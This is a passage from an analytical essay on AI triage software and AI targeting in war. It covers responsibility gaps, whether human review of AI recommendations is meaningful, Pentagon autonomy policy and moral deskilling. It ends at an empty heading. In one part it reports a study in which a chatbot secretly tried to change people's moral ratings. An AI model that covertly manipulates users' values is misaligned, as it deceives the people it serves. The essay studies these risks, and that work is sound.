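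Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is, but Königs could avoid this objection by dropping the term and saying that some harms are nobody's fault. Champagne's better argument is that people usually infer a manufacturer's carelessness from the harm its product did, and they can't do so if the harm came from the machine's own choice. But he also says that only autonomy "in its strict free-will-like version" produces gaps, and that nobody has yet built robots that make their own decisions. By that standard, software that matches ratings to a profile creates no gap.

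Simpson and Müller (2016) compare AI to bridges. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain, a bridge may collapse even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms if it reduced the total risk, minimized the risk to each person and failed as rarely as technology allows. The condition about each person is important in triage, because software could reduce the total risk and still fail nearly everyone with hidden bleeding.

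Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what needs proof, because nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI. Bridge engineers have established standards, but for triage software someone would still have to decide how many misrankings are tolerable, for which kinds of casualty and under what field conditions. Until someone does, it will be hard to tell a blameless failure from a careless one.

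### Accepting responsibility in advance

A military could instead find someone willing to answer for the software before using it. Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* proposes that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous machines do. Champagne also cites Maximilian Kiener's view that someone can accept responsibility after the event.

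If a general signed such an undertaking for triage software, the gunman's family would know whom to ask, and the medic would be less likely to become the scapegoat. The general would also have a strong reason to study the test results before signing. If no senior officer would sign, that would be a useful warning about the software.

But signing doesn't give the general control over a misreading that nobody could have foreseen. If the first premise is true and fair blame requires control, volunteering to take the blame doesn't make her guilty. She is more like a guarantor, who agrees to repay someone else's debt. A guarantor's promise is worth something only if she can be made to pay, so the general's undertaking would have to specify what she would lose, such as her command. It would also have to be voluntary, which is hard to ensure in an organization where refusing can damage a career.

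### Tragic choices and the case for leaving a gap

Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. His concern is tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet. In medical triage, his main example, a physician who can save only one of two patients may feel that she wronged the other even if she chose well. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, Danaher compares the unmet obligation to an unmet desire. A person who discovers that a belief is false gives it up, but a person who takes a holiday instead of a fellowship may go on wanting the fellowship.

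In Danaher's account, people cope with such choices by persuading themselves that nothing was lost, by letting someone else decide, or by deciding and living with the consequences. Letting another person decide only moves the distress to that person, as when social media companies employ moderators to look at traumatic content. Today's machines, as far as anyone can tell, feel no distress. Delegating to one could therefore relieve a medic without burdening anyone else, but only if the responsibility gap stays open and people don't trace the choice back to her and blame her for it.

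Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have reason to consider reliable. It does not cover the misread gunman, because his death resulted from a factual error. It applies more naturally to a choice between two casualties whose wounds are equally urgent.

Yet a coin could settle that case just as well. Danaher considers this objection and accepts lotteries where the considerations are finely balanced, as in triage. He thinks machines are more useful where the considerations are unequal or too numerous for a person to weigh, as in dividing a budget among hospitals. Unlike a coin, a machine also has a profile that somebody had to choose.

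Danaher discusses Ezio Di Nucci's objection that hospital managers who let software allocate resources are as responsible for the result as if they had decided themselves. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when the choice itself would burden anyone who made it. For example, two farmers who disagree about a field can do well to let an arbitrator divide it. This works partly because both farmers agreed to the arbitrator, whereas the gunman did not agree to the software.

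Organizations could also call a choice tragic to escape blame. Danaher responds that, before delegating, they should openly discuss whether the choice really is tragic and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of human agency. This discussion would expose some excuses, but it would also identify the people who approved the delegation, who would then bear part of the responsibility again.

In the Moment's design makes a gap of this kind harder to justify. Danaher concedes that algorithms can make tragic choices more burdensome by making trade-offs explicit, but responds that designers could sometimes build systems that hide how they weigh the considerations. In the Moment does the opposite by expressing moral priorities as numbers, such as a merit focus of 0.9. Hiding the number might ease the medic's conscience, but would make it harder to check that the software obeyed the Geneva Convention.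 She would also still have to treat one man while the other called out to her. Researchers could find out how much delegation would spare her by comparing later distress in medics who made such choices themselves and medics who followed the software.

According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Danaher focuses more on moral responsibility than on legal liability. Even if the medic should not be blamed, someone may still owe the dead man's family compensation.

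### Paying for accidental harm

The most serious gap may already exist in the law of war, even without AI. A state that breaks the rules owes compensation, but it generally owes nothing to civilians harmed in a lawful attack. Suppose the armed drone above the checkpoint fires at the gunman and kills a bystander whom its sensors missed. If everyone took the required precautions, the attack may have been lawful, and the bystander's family would have no right to payment. Autonomous weapons could widen this gap if more deaths came to count as unforeseeable accidents.

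A payment scheme could close the responsibility gap without deciding who was at fault. Danaher suggests social insurance funds that compensate people for serious unexpected harm without making any individual liable. Armed forces already do something similar when they pay benefits to the families of soldiers who die on duty. An enemy gunman's family gets no such benefits, so a fund for triage errors would have to cover these families explicitly.

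Who pays compensation affects how careful people are. Suppose a military medical agency expects ten deaths a year from misranking and must pay $200,000 for each, or $2 million in total. A $500,000 correction that prevents half of these deaths would save the agency $1 million in compensation in the first year, so it has a financial reason to make the correction even if nobody is blamed. If a general government fund paid the families instead, the agency would bear the cost of the correction and save nothing. Charging the agency that fields the software would keep the incentive that critics fear losing when nobody is blamed.

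Compensation would not give the family an explanation, and a state could come to treat the payments as a routine cost of using bad software. A compensation scheme that published the cause of each death would help with both problems.

### Whether only a moral agent may decide

Another objection is that only a being that can grasp what a death means may decide who lives. This objection would remain even if the software rarely failed, a general answered for it and every family received compensation. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* describes a version by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who argue that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a set of rules and that autonomous weapons can't act for the right reasons. The paper rejects their argument, along with Sparrow's, and concludes that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

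The claim about rules has practical consequences in triage. Suppose two soldiers have equally urgent wounds, and one of them tells the medic to start with his friend. She understands at once why this matters. A language model might notice the request, but a calculation based on the four attributes that McVay and colleagues tested would not count it, because none of those attributes covers a patient's generosity. Developers could add a fifth attribute afterwards, but some later case would depend on something else. The objection is weaker against sorting by urgency alone, where the relevant facts are mostly medical and medics already use fixed categories.

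The claim about reasons is harder to defend. A coin can't understand a death either, yet many people would accept a coin toss between two equally urgent patients. If the medic's choice to toss the coin counts as the moral decision, then so does the choice to use triage software by a commander who understands what is at stake. But ranking a man second for lack of merit is a judgment of him in a way that a coin toss is not, and he may reasonably feel that only someone who can understand his life should make it.

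In later work, Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons don't convey respect for the enemy and may even convey disrespect. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that this doesn't distinguish them from weapons that people already accept. An artillery shell conveys no respect to the person it kills, and the gunner may never see him. This reply helps defenders of triage software less, because it compares one way of killing with another. A medic's treatment can show a wounded enemy that she regards him as a patient, and the choice to treat him first may help show it.

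If respect depends partly on how people understand an act, public attitudes are relevant evidence, although they can't show whether machines should be allowed to decide. The evidence is mixed. Bigman and Gray found that people are averse to machines making such decisions, but Candrian and Scherer's findings conflict with theirs. Neither result shows how a wounded soldier would feel about a machine deciding that he should wait for treatment. An army could ask its own soldiers before deployment whether they would accept this, but it has no practical way to ask the enemy soldiers its medics will also have to treat.

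## The reply that the algorithm only supports human judgment

Many objections to delegation lose their force if the software never decides whom to treat first. Suppose an explosion wounds six people, each wearing a pulse sensor, and the software shows the only medic that one woman's pulse has climbed from 90 to 130 in five minutes. The medic couldn't have watched six pulses at once, so the software gives her information she would otherwise have lacked. She goes to the woman, sees how pale the woman is and starts treatment. Because the medic made the choice herself, she can explain it and answer for it, and she stays in practice at making such choices.

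Software could support the moral part of the decision too. If the medic is about to treat a man from her own unit before an enemy soldier in greater danger, it could warn her that the Geneva Convention forbids this. McVay and colleagues suggest that researchers could study a related question, whether software like In the Moment's could help decision-makers understand the trade-offs between courses of action.

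In its January 2026 article, Kitware presents its In the Moment software as a support for human judgment. The US government says much the same about weapons. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee during the war with Iran that "humans make decisions" and that AI "is not making lethal decisions".

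### What DARPA asked for

DARPA originally wanted In the Moment to produce "human-off-the-loop" algorithms. Its March 2022 call excluded designs that need a person for the difficult decisions, so a tool that could only advise a medic would have been out of scope. The exclusion applied to operational use as well as to the program's tests. DARPA also described both of its example uses as "fully-autonomous".

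A defender can point out that DARPA's focus on off-the-loop decisions was partly a research choice. DARPA wrote that it would concentrate on them to understand the limits of its method for matching software to people. Software that can decide alone can also advise, so an army could use the program's results and keep its medics in charge. But DARPA also wanted to make it possible to field the software, and it wrote that a hospital commander would need to trust the software enough to use it off the loop. In that example, the commander exercises her judgment while tuning the software, before the casualties arrive.

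Descriptions of the program have broadened since then, but there is no clear date on which its purpose changed. Turek was already allowing for human overrides in June 2023. Yet DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) still stated the program's hypothesis in terms of people's willingness to delegate. DARPA also describes a follow-on research topic as drawing on work "centered on the expansion of 'human off the loop' algorithms".

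McVay and colleagues' undated slides, which probably come from after April 2025, list three uses in military medicine: emergency back-up, force multiplier and decision support for a patient advocate. The slides present these as potential future research, so they don't establish a new purpose, and the uses leave people with very different roles:

- **Emergency back-up** presumably means that the software takes over when no medic is available, which would put it off the loop.
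- **A force multiplier** lets one medic care for more people. If she has ten minutes and the software raises her load from 10 casualties to 20, her time for each falls from 60 seconds to 30, which makes it harder for her to check its advice.
- **Patient-advocate support** would bring a patient's own lifestyle and treatment priorities into medical decisions. This fits the reply best, because the software would inform a clinician about the patient's values instead of applying someone else's.

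The reply applies differently to ASIMOV, which does not build a system that makes decisions. Its readiness scores would inform the officials who decide whether to field a weapon, so in that sense ASIMOV supports human judgment. But the weapon it scores might later choose targets without human involvement.

### When support is real

A medic who taps "accept" on a ranking of casualties has made the decision only if she could have rejected the ranking for a good reason. To do that, she needs time to examine the casualties, information independent of the algorithm's recommendation, and the authority to reject it without fear of punishment. Her superiors also need a record of how often medics reject recommendations, because otherwise they can't tell whether these conditions hold.

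Independent information has to come from a source other than the software. Suppose the software misreads a man's silence and ranks him as stable. If the display gives the medic "stable" as the reason, its explanation repeats the mistake, but she can check by feeling his pulse. People who review targets may find independent evidence harder to get, since they usually can't walk up and look. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, adds that the military has difficulty inspecting proprietary targeting algorithms for biases that could lead them to mistake civilians for military targets.

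A medic's formal authority to refuse a recommendation means little if using it endangers their career. Suppose superiors investigate every death that follows a refusal but none that follow an accepted recommendation. Even a medic who is fairly sure that the software is wrong would then be safer accepting its advice. Investigating both kinds of death in the same way would remove that incentive.

The override rate can reveal hurried approval. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the careful reviewer overrode 95 recommendations and the hurried one only 28, so an inspector could use the log to tell them apart. But a reviewer who overrode 9.5% of recommendations at random would also override 95, and would make the results worse, so the inspector would also have to check a sample of cases against what surgeons later found. For choices without a right answer, the inspector could compare how often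 medics override the software in the field with how often they disagree with it in exercises where they decide before seeing its advice.

Keeping such a record requires monitoring the software after deployment, and the Pentagon does not reliably plan for it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages it. The ten come from more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common the problem is.

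### One minute and ten minutes

Suppose the medic with six casualties needs 20 seconds to examine each, and the software has ranked all six. She has one minute to decide the order of treatment in one version of the case and ten minutes in the other.

| | One minute | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Time to examine | Three of the six casualties | All six in two minutes, with eight to spare |
| Independent information | None about the other three | Her own findings on everyone |
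| Authority to refuse | Of real use only for the three she has seen | Of use for the whole ranking, with time to radio a superior |
| Record of refusals | Automatic log of what she did | Log plus a short reason |

She has one minute to approve a ranking of six people, which is enough time to see three of them. If she examines the top three, she never reaches a woman with hidden bleeding whom the software has ranked last. If she picks three at random, she has an even chance of reaching the woman. Starting from the bottom would catch this kind of mistake better, but it would delay people who probably do need help first.

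Software can still support the medic in that minute if it gives her less to check. When it alerts her that one casualty's pulse is rising, she can examine that person in 20 seconds and confirm or dismiss the alert, whereas she has to accept most of the ranking on trust.

With ten minutes, the medic can meet all the conditions if her orders let her refuse. Someone may be bleeding to death, so she would spend only part of that time deliberating. She could examine everyone, start with the most urgent casualty and reconsider the order of the rest as she works. She could also find out who attacked whom and think about whether that should matter.

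A medic with one minute to act cannot settle whether a patient's guilt should affect priority for treatment. If the software's ranking is based partly on merit, she would have little choice but to adopt the moral view built into it. Her commander can avoid this by settling the question beforehand. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention already settles it for wounded enemy soldiers.

### AI targeting in Gaza and Iran

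Armed forces already use AI to recommend targets. Lyngaas describes a March 2026 video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated Palantir's Maven Smart System. The software identifies potential targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Lyngaas also cites unnamed sources familiar with US operations, who said tools including Anthropic's model Claude flagged potential targets in Iran for commanders.

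US Central Command claimed that its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. That averages about one target every 86 seconds. But the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each decision, because many teams can work at once and planners may choose targets long before a war begins. If 50 teams had divided the work equally, each would have had about 72 minutes per target.

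Batt (2026), in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight*, alleges that US personnel spent seconds approving AI-generated targets in Iran without properly considering the harm to civilians, which she calls a war crime. She is a lawyer at the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that has made the same argument in a court brief. Hegseth and Pentagon spokesmen insist that the military follows the law. Neither Batt nor Hegseth gives figures for how long the reviews took or how many targets reviewers rejected, which would best settle the dispute.

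The most disputed case is a US strike in February 2026 that hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children were killed. Some Democrats in Congress have asked whether AI was partly at fault. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), a campaigner's article strongly critical of military AI, acknowledges that most of the blame has fallen on human error. No one has proven that an AI recommendation contributed to the strike.

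For Gaza, Batt cites a calculation that Israel bombed two targets a minute at the height of its air campaign. She also writes that people approved AI-selected targets in seconds, and that some checked only whether the target was male. The Israeli military disputes such accounts. As with the Iran figure, the rate of bombing can't show how long the reviews took. The allegation about checking only a target's sex is more serious. If it is accurate, those reviewers were formally in the loop but had almost no independent information about whether the target was a fighter.

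Poor records make such allegations hard to test. Hehir reports that the US government, when asked about civilian deaths in 2024 strikes in Iraq that had reportedly involved AI, said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Without that information, nobody can calculate how often people rejected the software's advice.

At a hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning supports the case for requiring more than a reviewer's signature, but it is the judgment of critics and doesn't measure what reviewers do.

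Even if the worst allegations are true, they don't show that medics would approve triage rankings in the same way. If an officer refuses a proposed strike, usually nobody is killed by it, so caution protects the people on the list. A medic who refuses a ranking still has to put someone first, and a patient may die while she decides. She can usually see and touch her patients, while an officer may depend on the same sensor data that the software used.

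The number of decisions also grows for different reasons in targeting and in medical care. A force that can process targets faster can choose to strike more of them, so the time saved won't necessarily go into more careful review. A medic doesn't choose how many people are wounded, but her commanders choose how many medics to send. If they treat the software as a reason to send fewer, each medic will have less time for each casualty.

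### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The law of war makes commanders responsible for limiting civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use. But as Lyngaas explains, it sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in choosing and striking targets. The Pentagon's main policy on the subject is *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

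This wording does not require a person to approve each target. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty prohibiting weapons that lack meaningful human control, objects that the directive bans no autonomous weapon outright and does not make clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The Pentagon removed several references to "control" in 2023. An official explained that the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment".

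The directive is more specific about testing and review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and have interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. High-level officials can waive these reviews for urgent military need. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed such a review. When Human Rights Watch and other groups asked in 2023 whether any had since gone through one, an official declined to discuss individual systems.

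These rules govern weapons. Software that ranks the wounded uses no force, so the directive does not ensure that a medic will still make the decision. Software that draws up target lists also seems to fall largely outside it. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

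Some of the directive's rules could still serve as a model for triage. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or intended missions change substantially. Under a similar rule, triage software would need new approval if it used a new language model or a target profile that gave more weight to merit.

The directive may be about to change, or may have changed already. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on June 5, 2026, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was September 3, 2026, but it is not confirmed whether the Pentagon has issued a revision. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week after the order, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would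 reduce the risks if an update shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Either change would weaken the reply that humans remain in charge, which depends on people having the time and knowledge to refuse.

### When no medic can decide

Keeping a medic in charge does not help a casualty whom no medic can reach. Smith and colleagues argue that off-the-loop AI is urgently needed where people must act within seconds and human oversight would cause unacceptable delay. They describe how, after the 2017 mass shooting at a Las Vegas concert, a small team at a nearby hospital had to decide quickly whom to treat among more than 200 people with gunshot wounds. That team had some time and expertise, but a soldier alone with his wounded friends may have neither.

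Waiting for a better decision can do more harm than the better decision prevents. In an invented example, a casualty has an 80% chance of survival with the right treatment and a 40% chance with the wrong one. The software chooses correctly 90% of the time, and a surgeon who reviews its choice over the radio raises that to 95%.

| | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% |
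| With the surgeon's review, before counting delay | 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 40% = 78% |

The review raises the casualty's chance of survival by 2 percentage points. If each minute of waiting lowers that chance by 1 point, a review that takes longer than two minutes does more harm than good, and a ten-minute review lowers the chance to 68%.

Approval by someone who can't judge the advice is worse still. Suppose an algorithm is right 90% of the time, and a soldier with little medical training rejects one recommendation in five, whether it is right or wrong. Even if he made the right choice every time he rejected wrong advice, accuracy would fall to 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Requiring his approval would keep a human in the loop but lead to more wrong decisions about the wounded.

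An enemy can also cut the link to a better-qualified person elsewhere. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. The same jamming could cut off a remote surgeon from a wounded soldier. The moral case for letting software continue alone is much stronger when it is treating the soldier, who may die waiting, than when it is controlling a drone that can hold its fire.

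The need for speed is a good argument for removing the human in some emergencies, but it doesn't justify everything that In the Moment's software can be set to do. It gives no reason to weigh a patient's guilt or unit, because a rule that treats the most urgent casualty first is at least as quick to apply. DARPA argued in its 2022 call that priorities fixed in advance, like those of a self-driving car, would be too rigid because a commander's intent may change from one situation to the next. That is a fair point about whether to search for more casualties or stay with those already found, but not about the order in which to treat wounded soldiers, which Article 12 ties to medical urgency in every situation.

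The argument also depends on when a medic counts as unavailable. If any delay is enough, the argument would justify taking the decision away from the medic with one minute, who can still examine three people. The software could instead take over only if nobody qualified answers within a set number of seconds, and hand the decision back once somebody does. The certification model that DARPA requested could specify that waiting time and require tests showing that casualties do better under the software than when they wait for a person.

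## Loss of moral skill among military personnel

Software that returns a decision to a medic when one becomes available helps only if the medic can still make that decision well. Moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgment through lack of practice, could leave the medic unable to do so. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argues that automation could cause such deskilling across the military profession. *Protecting Our Warrior Ethos Tomorrow*, a later article in a U.S. Naval Institute journal, warns that armed forces that hand moral judgments to machines risk "morally deskilling" their people.

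### How practice produces moral judgment

Vallor starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire moral skill much as they acquire other skills, by practising. A person learns honesty by telling the truth many times, at first following an honest person's example, and gradually learns whom to tell, when, and how much. Virtue also requires her to act on what she knows, reliably and for the right reasons. But without the skill, even a medic who strongly wants to do right will often fail.

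According to Vallor, people become expert by making the same kind of decision repeatedly, learning from their mistakes and successes, and taking correction from experts. When a machine makes the decisions, people lose both the practice and the correction. Approving or vetoing its choices exercises a much narrower skill, especially if the supervisor has a fraction of a second for each choice or watches dozens of machines at once. Yet to overrule the machine well, the supervisor needs expertise that she can gain only by making such decisions herself. One of Vallor's examples is a supervisor who approves automatic counter-attacks on computer networks in a profession where people no longer make those decisions.

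Automation bias keeps a skilled medic from using her judgment, whereas moral deskilling would leave her with less of it, even if she had time to examine every patient and full authority to overrule the algorithm.

Vallor argues that soldiers have moral skill to lose even if they seldom have time for moral reflection. She accepts that many decisions in war are snap judgments, but argues that good snap judgments depend on trained judgment. An expert can see the right course quickly, without working through principles.

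Vallor also values moral skill for its own sake. People regret losing handicrafts even when machines make equally good products, and she thinks losing moral skill would be far worse, even if machines made better decisions than soldiers. Her view is hard to accept in triage. If software saved five more of every 100 casualties, few people would let those five die so that medics could stay in practice. The practical argument for preserving moral skill, that somebody must be able to supervise the software, is stronger.

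Vallor treats automation's effect on skill as an empirical question, and notes that computers freed many office workers for more demanding tasks. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), she sees a similar possibility of moral upskilling, but doubts that market and cultural forces currently favour it. Deskilling can also happen without AI. Decision trees and legalistic templates can replace moral reasoning, and medics sorted casualties into fixed categories long before anyone proposed using AI.

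### A medic who lets the software decide

Suppose a new medic faces two mass-casualty events a year, each with one hard choice about whom to treat first. After five years, she will have made ten such decisions if she decides for herself and talks each one over with a senior medic, but none if she always accepts the software's ranking. Suppose she always accepts it, and in the sixth year the software puts a lightly wounded man from her own unit ahead of an enemy soldier in greater danger. She is free to refuse, but because she has never made such a choice herself, she doesn't notice anything wrong with the ranking.

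In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, each with a right answer, the software was right in 900. A careful reviewer raised the total to 905 by correcting half of the software's mistakes, even though she overrode 5% of its right advice. If lack of practice meant that she corrected only a fifth of the mistakes and still overrode as much right advice, the total would fall to 875. Because the software would get more cases right without her, her commander would have a reason to let it decide alone, and she would lose the practice she had left.

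Deskilling could eventually affect the software too. The In the Moment program copies the judgment of people whom the military already trusts, who presumably developed it by making decisions themselves. If the next generation delegates those decisions, there will be fewer such people to copy, and fewer who can tell whether a target profile is good. Vallor considers whether software engineers could acquire the moral skill instead, but they would also need practice, which textbooks on ethics and the law of war can't provide.

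### Systematic killing and moral restraint

Even people with good judgment may stop using it when an organization turns killing into a technical process. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, make this argument about autonomous weapons, using three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman identified in his work on mass violence:

- **Authorization:** people defer to an authority that approves the violence. With autonomous weapons, the machine's apparent superiority gives it this authority.
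- **Routinization:** the work becomes a series of technical steps, which leaves few moments for anyone to ask whether it is right.
- **Dehumanization:** targets become objects in a system, and the people who kill them lose their sense of making choices of their own.

The evidence for this loss of moral skill is historical. In Vietnam, US commanders measured success by counting enemy dead, which encouraged troops to treat almost anyone as an enemy. Barack Obama said of the US drone program that its machinery "started becoming too easy". These cases show that killing can become routine while people still make the decisions, but they don't show how much autonomous weapons would add to the problem. Renic and Schwarz also acknowledge accounts of drone strikes that stress how intimate and distressing the work is. They don't object to all systems, since the laws of war are a set of fixed rules.

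Their argument applies only partly to medical care. The part about authorization applies best, since a medic who would hesitate to leave a man waiting may stop hesitating once approved software has ranked him last. Routinization could also affect her, but a routine can protect patients too, because a medic who treats the most urgent casualty first out of habit is less likely to favour her friends.

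Dehumanization is the concern that carries over least to medics, because they touch their patients, may talk to them and are trying to keep them alive. It would become more likely if a screen showed medics each casualty's merit rating before they reached him. *Deskilling dilemma*, a medical article, describes a related danger, that clinicians may become less prepared to notice when an AI's suggestion conflicts with a patient's interests or values, but it gives no measurements of this.

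### What happened to doctors' unaided detection

The most direct evidence that experienced professionals get worse after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the software in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or a cancer fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

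The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, largely because the suspension of a national screening program had freed capacity. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but it was much larger among the five female doctors (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than among the 14 male doctors (from 25.2% to 22.4%), whose fall could be due to chance.

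Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. They may have become worse at finding adenomas, or a change in patients or workload may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The difference could also be due to chance.

It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or merely paid less attention. They still practised without the software, because the centres switched it on only on certain days, and 47% of the examinations in the second period were unaided. A skill built over decades seems unlikely to fade in three months of part-time practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on AI may be less motivated and less focused without it. A reminder might quickly restore a medic's attention, but lost skill would require retraining.

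*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no such decline. It analysed 4,712 patients over three years at a single centre that had AI in half of its examination units. Detection rates without AI stayed stable, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. This study was longer, but it was also observational and excluded examinations by novices. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

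Novices may face a greater risk because they could fail to acquire the skill at all. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI was available and fell slightly elsewhere. The study did not test how doctors performed after losing the software, and an accompanying editorial warned that AI might hide trainees' lack of skill until they had to work without it. A medic given triage software in her first year would be in the same position as those trainees.

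### Moral judgment after AI advice

Finding adenomas is a perceptual task with a right answer, so these results may not apply to the choice between an attacker and his victim. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI help improved performance, but people then did worse without it and were more likely to give up. A medic who gives up on a hard moral case may simply take the first option that seems acceptable. But the trials concerned short-term effects, and the tasks were not moral ones.

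Experiments on moral judgment have mostly measured whether AI changes people's views. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that an AI's stated reasons can shape moral judgments, and *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced them even when it came without an argument.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts that the chatbot had tried to excuse fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a 9-point scale right after the conversation, and to 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings of acts discussed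 with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly.

The persuasive chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer again, so the drift could explain the change in ratings. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this explanation because their average rating was already near the middle, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. Even if the chatbot did change people's views, that doesn't show they lost moral skill, because someone who becomes more lenient about favouring relatives may be judging worse or may have heard a good argument.

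None of these experiments tested soldiers or medics, and no known study has measured their moral judgment after a period of relying on AI. The claim that triage software would erode medics' moral skill therefore rests on Vallor's reasoning and on analogies with other skills.

### Whether rare decisions count as practice

Most medics may face too few mass-casualty events to learn much from the decisions they make in them. Two hard choices a year is very little practice for any skill, and medics can't find out afterward whether a wounded attacker should have waited for treatment.

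If this is right, medics would lose little learning by delegating those few choices. They must then already be getting their moral skill elsewhere, for example from exercises, older colleagues and everyday decisions about whose pain to treat first. Delegation would do more damage if it spread to these everyday decisions, and software that a unit carries for emergencies could easily come into daily use. Because medics rarely face the emergency choices, it is also more important that they practise for them in other ways.

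The lack of right answers makes it harder to say what it means to get better at moral judgment. But people can improve at part of the skill without agreeing about the attacker and the victim. A medic can learn to notice that a patient has asked her to treat his friend first, to recognize an order of treatment that the Geneva Convention forbids, and to give reasons that she still accepts the next day. Colleagues who disagree about merit can still correct one another on all three.

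### Practising against the software

Exercises could supply far more cases than war does. With ten cases a month, a medic would make 120 decisions a year instead of two. Software like In the Moment's could make the exercises more useful if the medic decided first and then saw what versions of the software with different profiles chose. She would have to explain why she disagreed with them.

The program's questionnaires could help even if no algorithm made the decisions. If a medic put her own unit first in 14 of 20 cases where an outsider was in greater danger, a senior medic could show her the pattern and discuss it with her. Vallor similarly suggests that AI could give soldiers feedback on how well their habits fit military norms such as restraint, or point out morally important features of the battlefield, while leaving the decisions to them.

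Vallor doubts that war games and virtual reality have enough detail and moral weight to produce genuine virtue. Her doubt is most convincing about courage and compassion under fire, since nobody dies in an exercise. Exercises seem better suited to teaching medics what to notice and what the law requires. Even so, a medic might learn to give the answers her instructors like and then favour her friends in the field.

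Weak evidence suggests that AI can broaden moral reasoning. In *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), 29 people considered whether a company should tell customers about a product defect. Most favoured telling them in every condition of AI use, but their reasoning differed between conditions, and using AI may have led some to consider more perspectives. The sample was tiny, and the pilot did not establish whether people reasoned more broadly on their own afterwards. A training tool could also push every medic towards the same view, so trainers should show them several profiles without presenting any one as the answer.

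### Sparing medics moral injury

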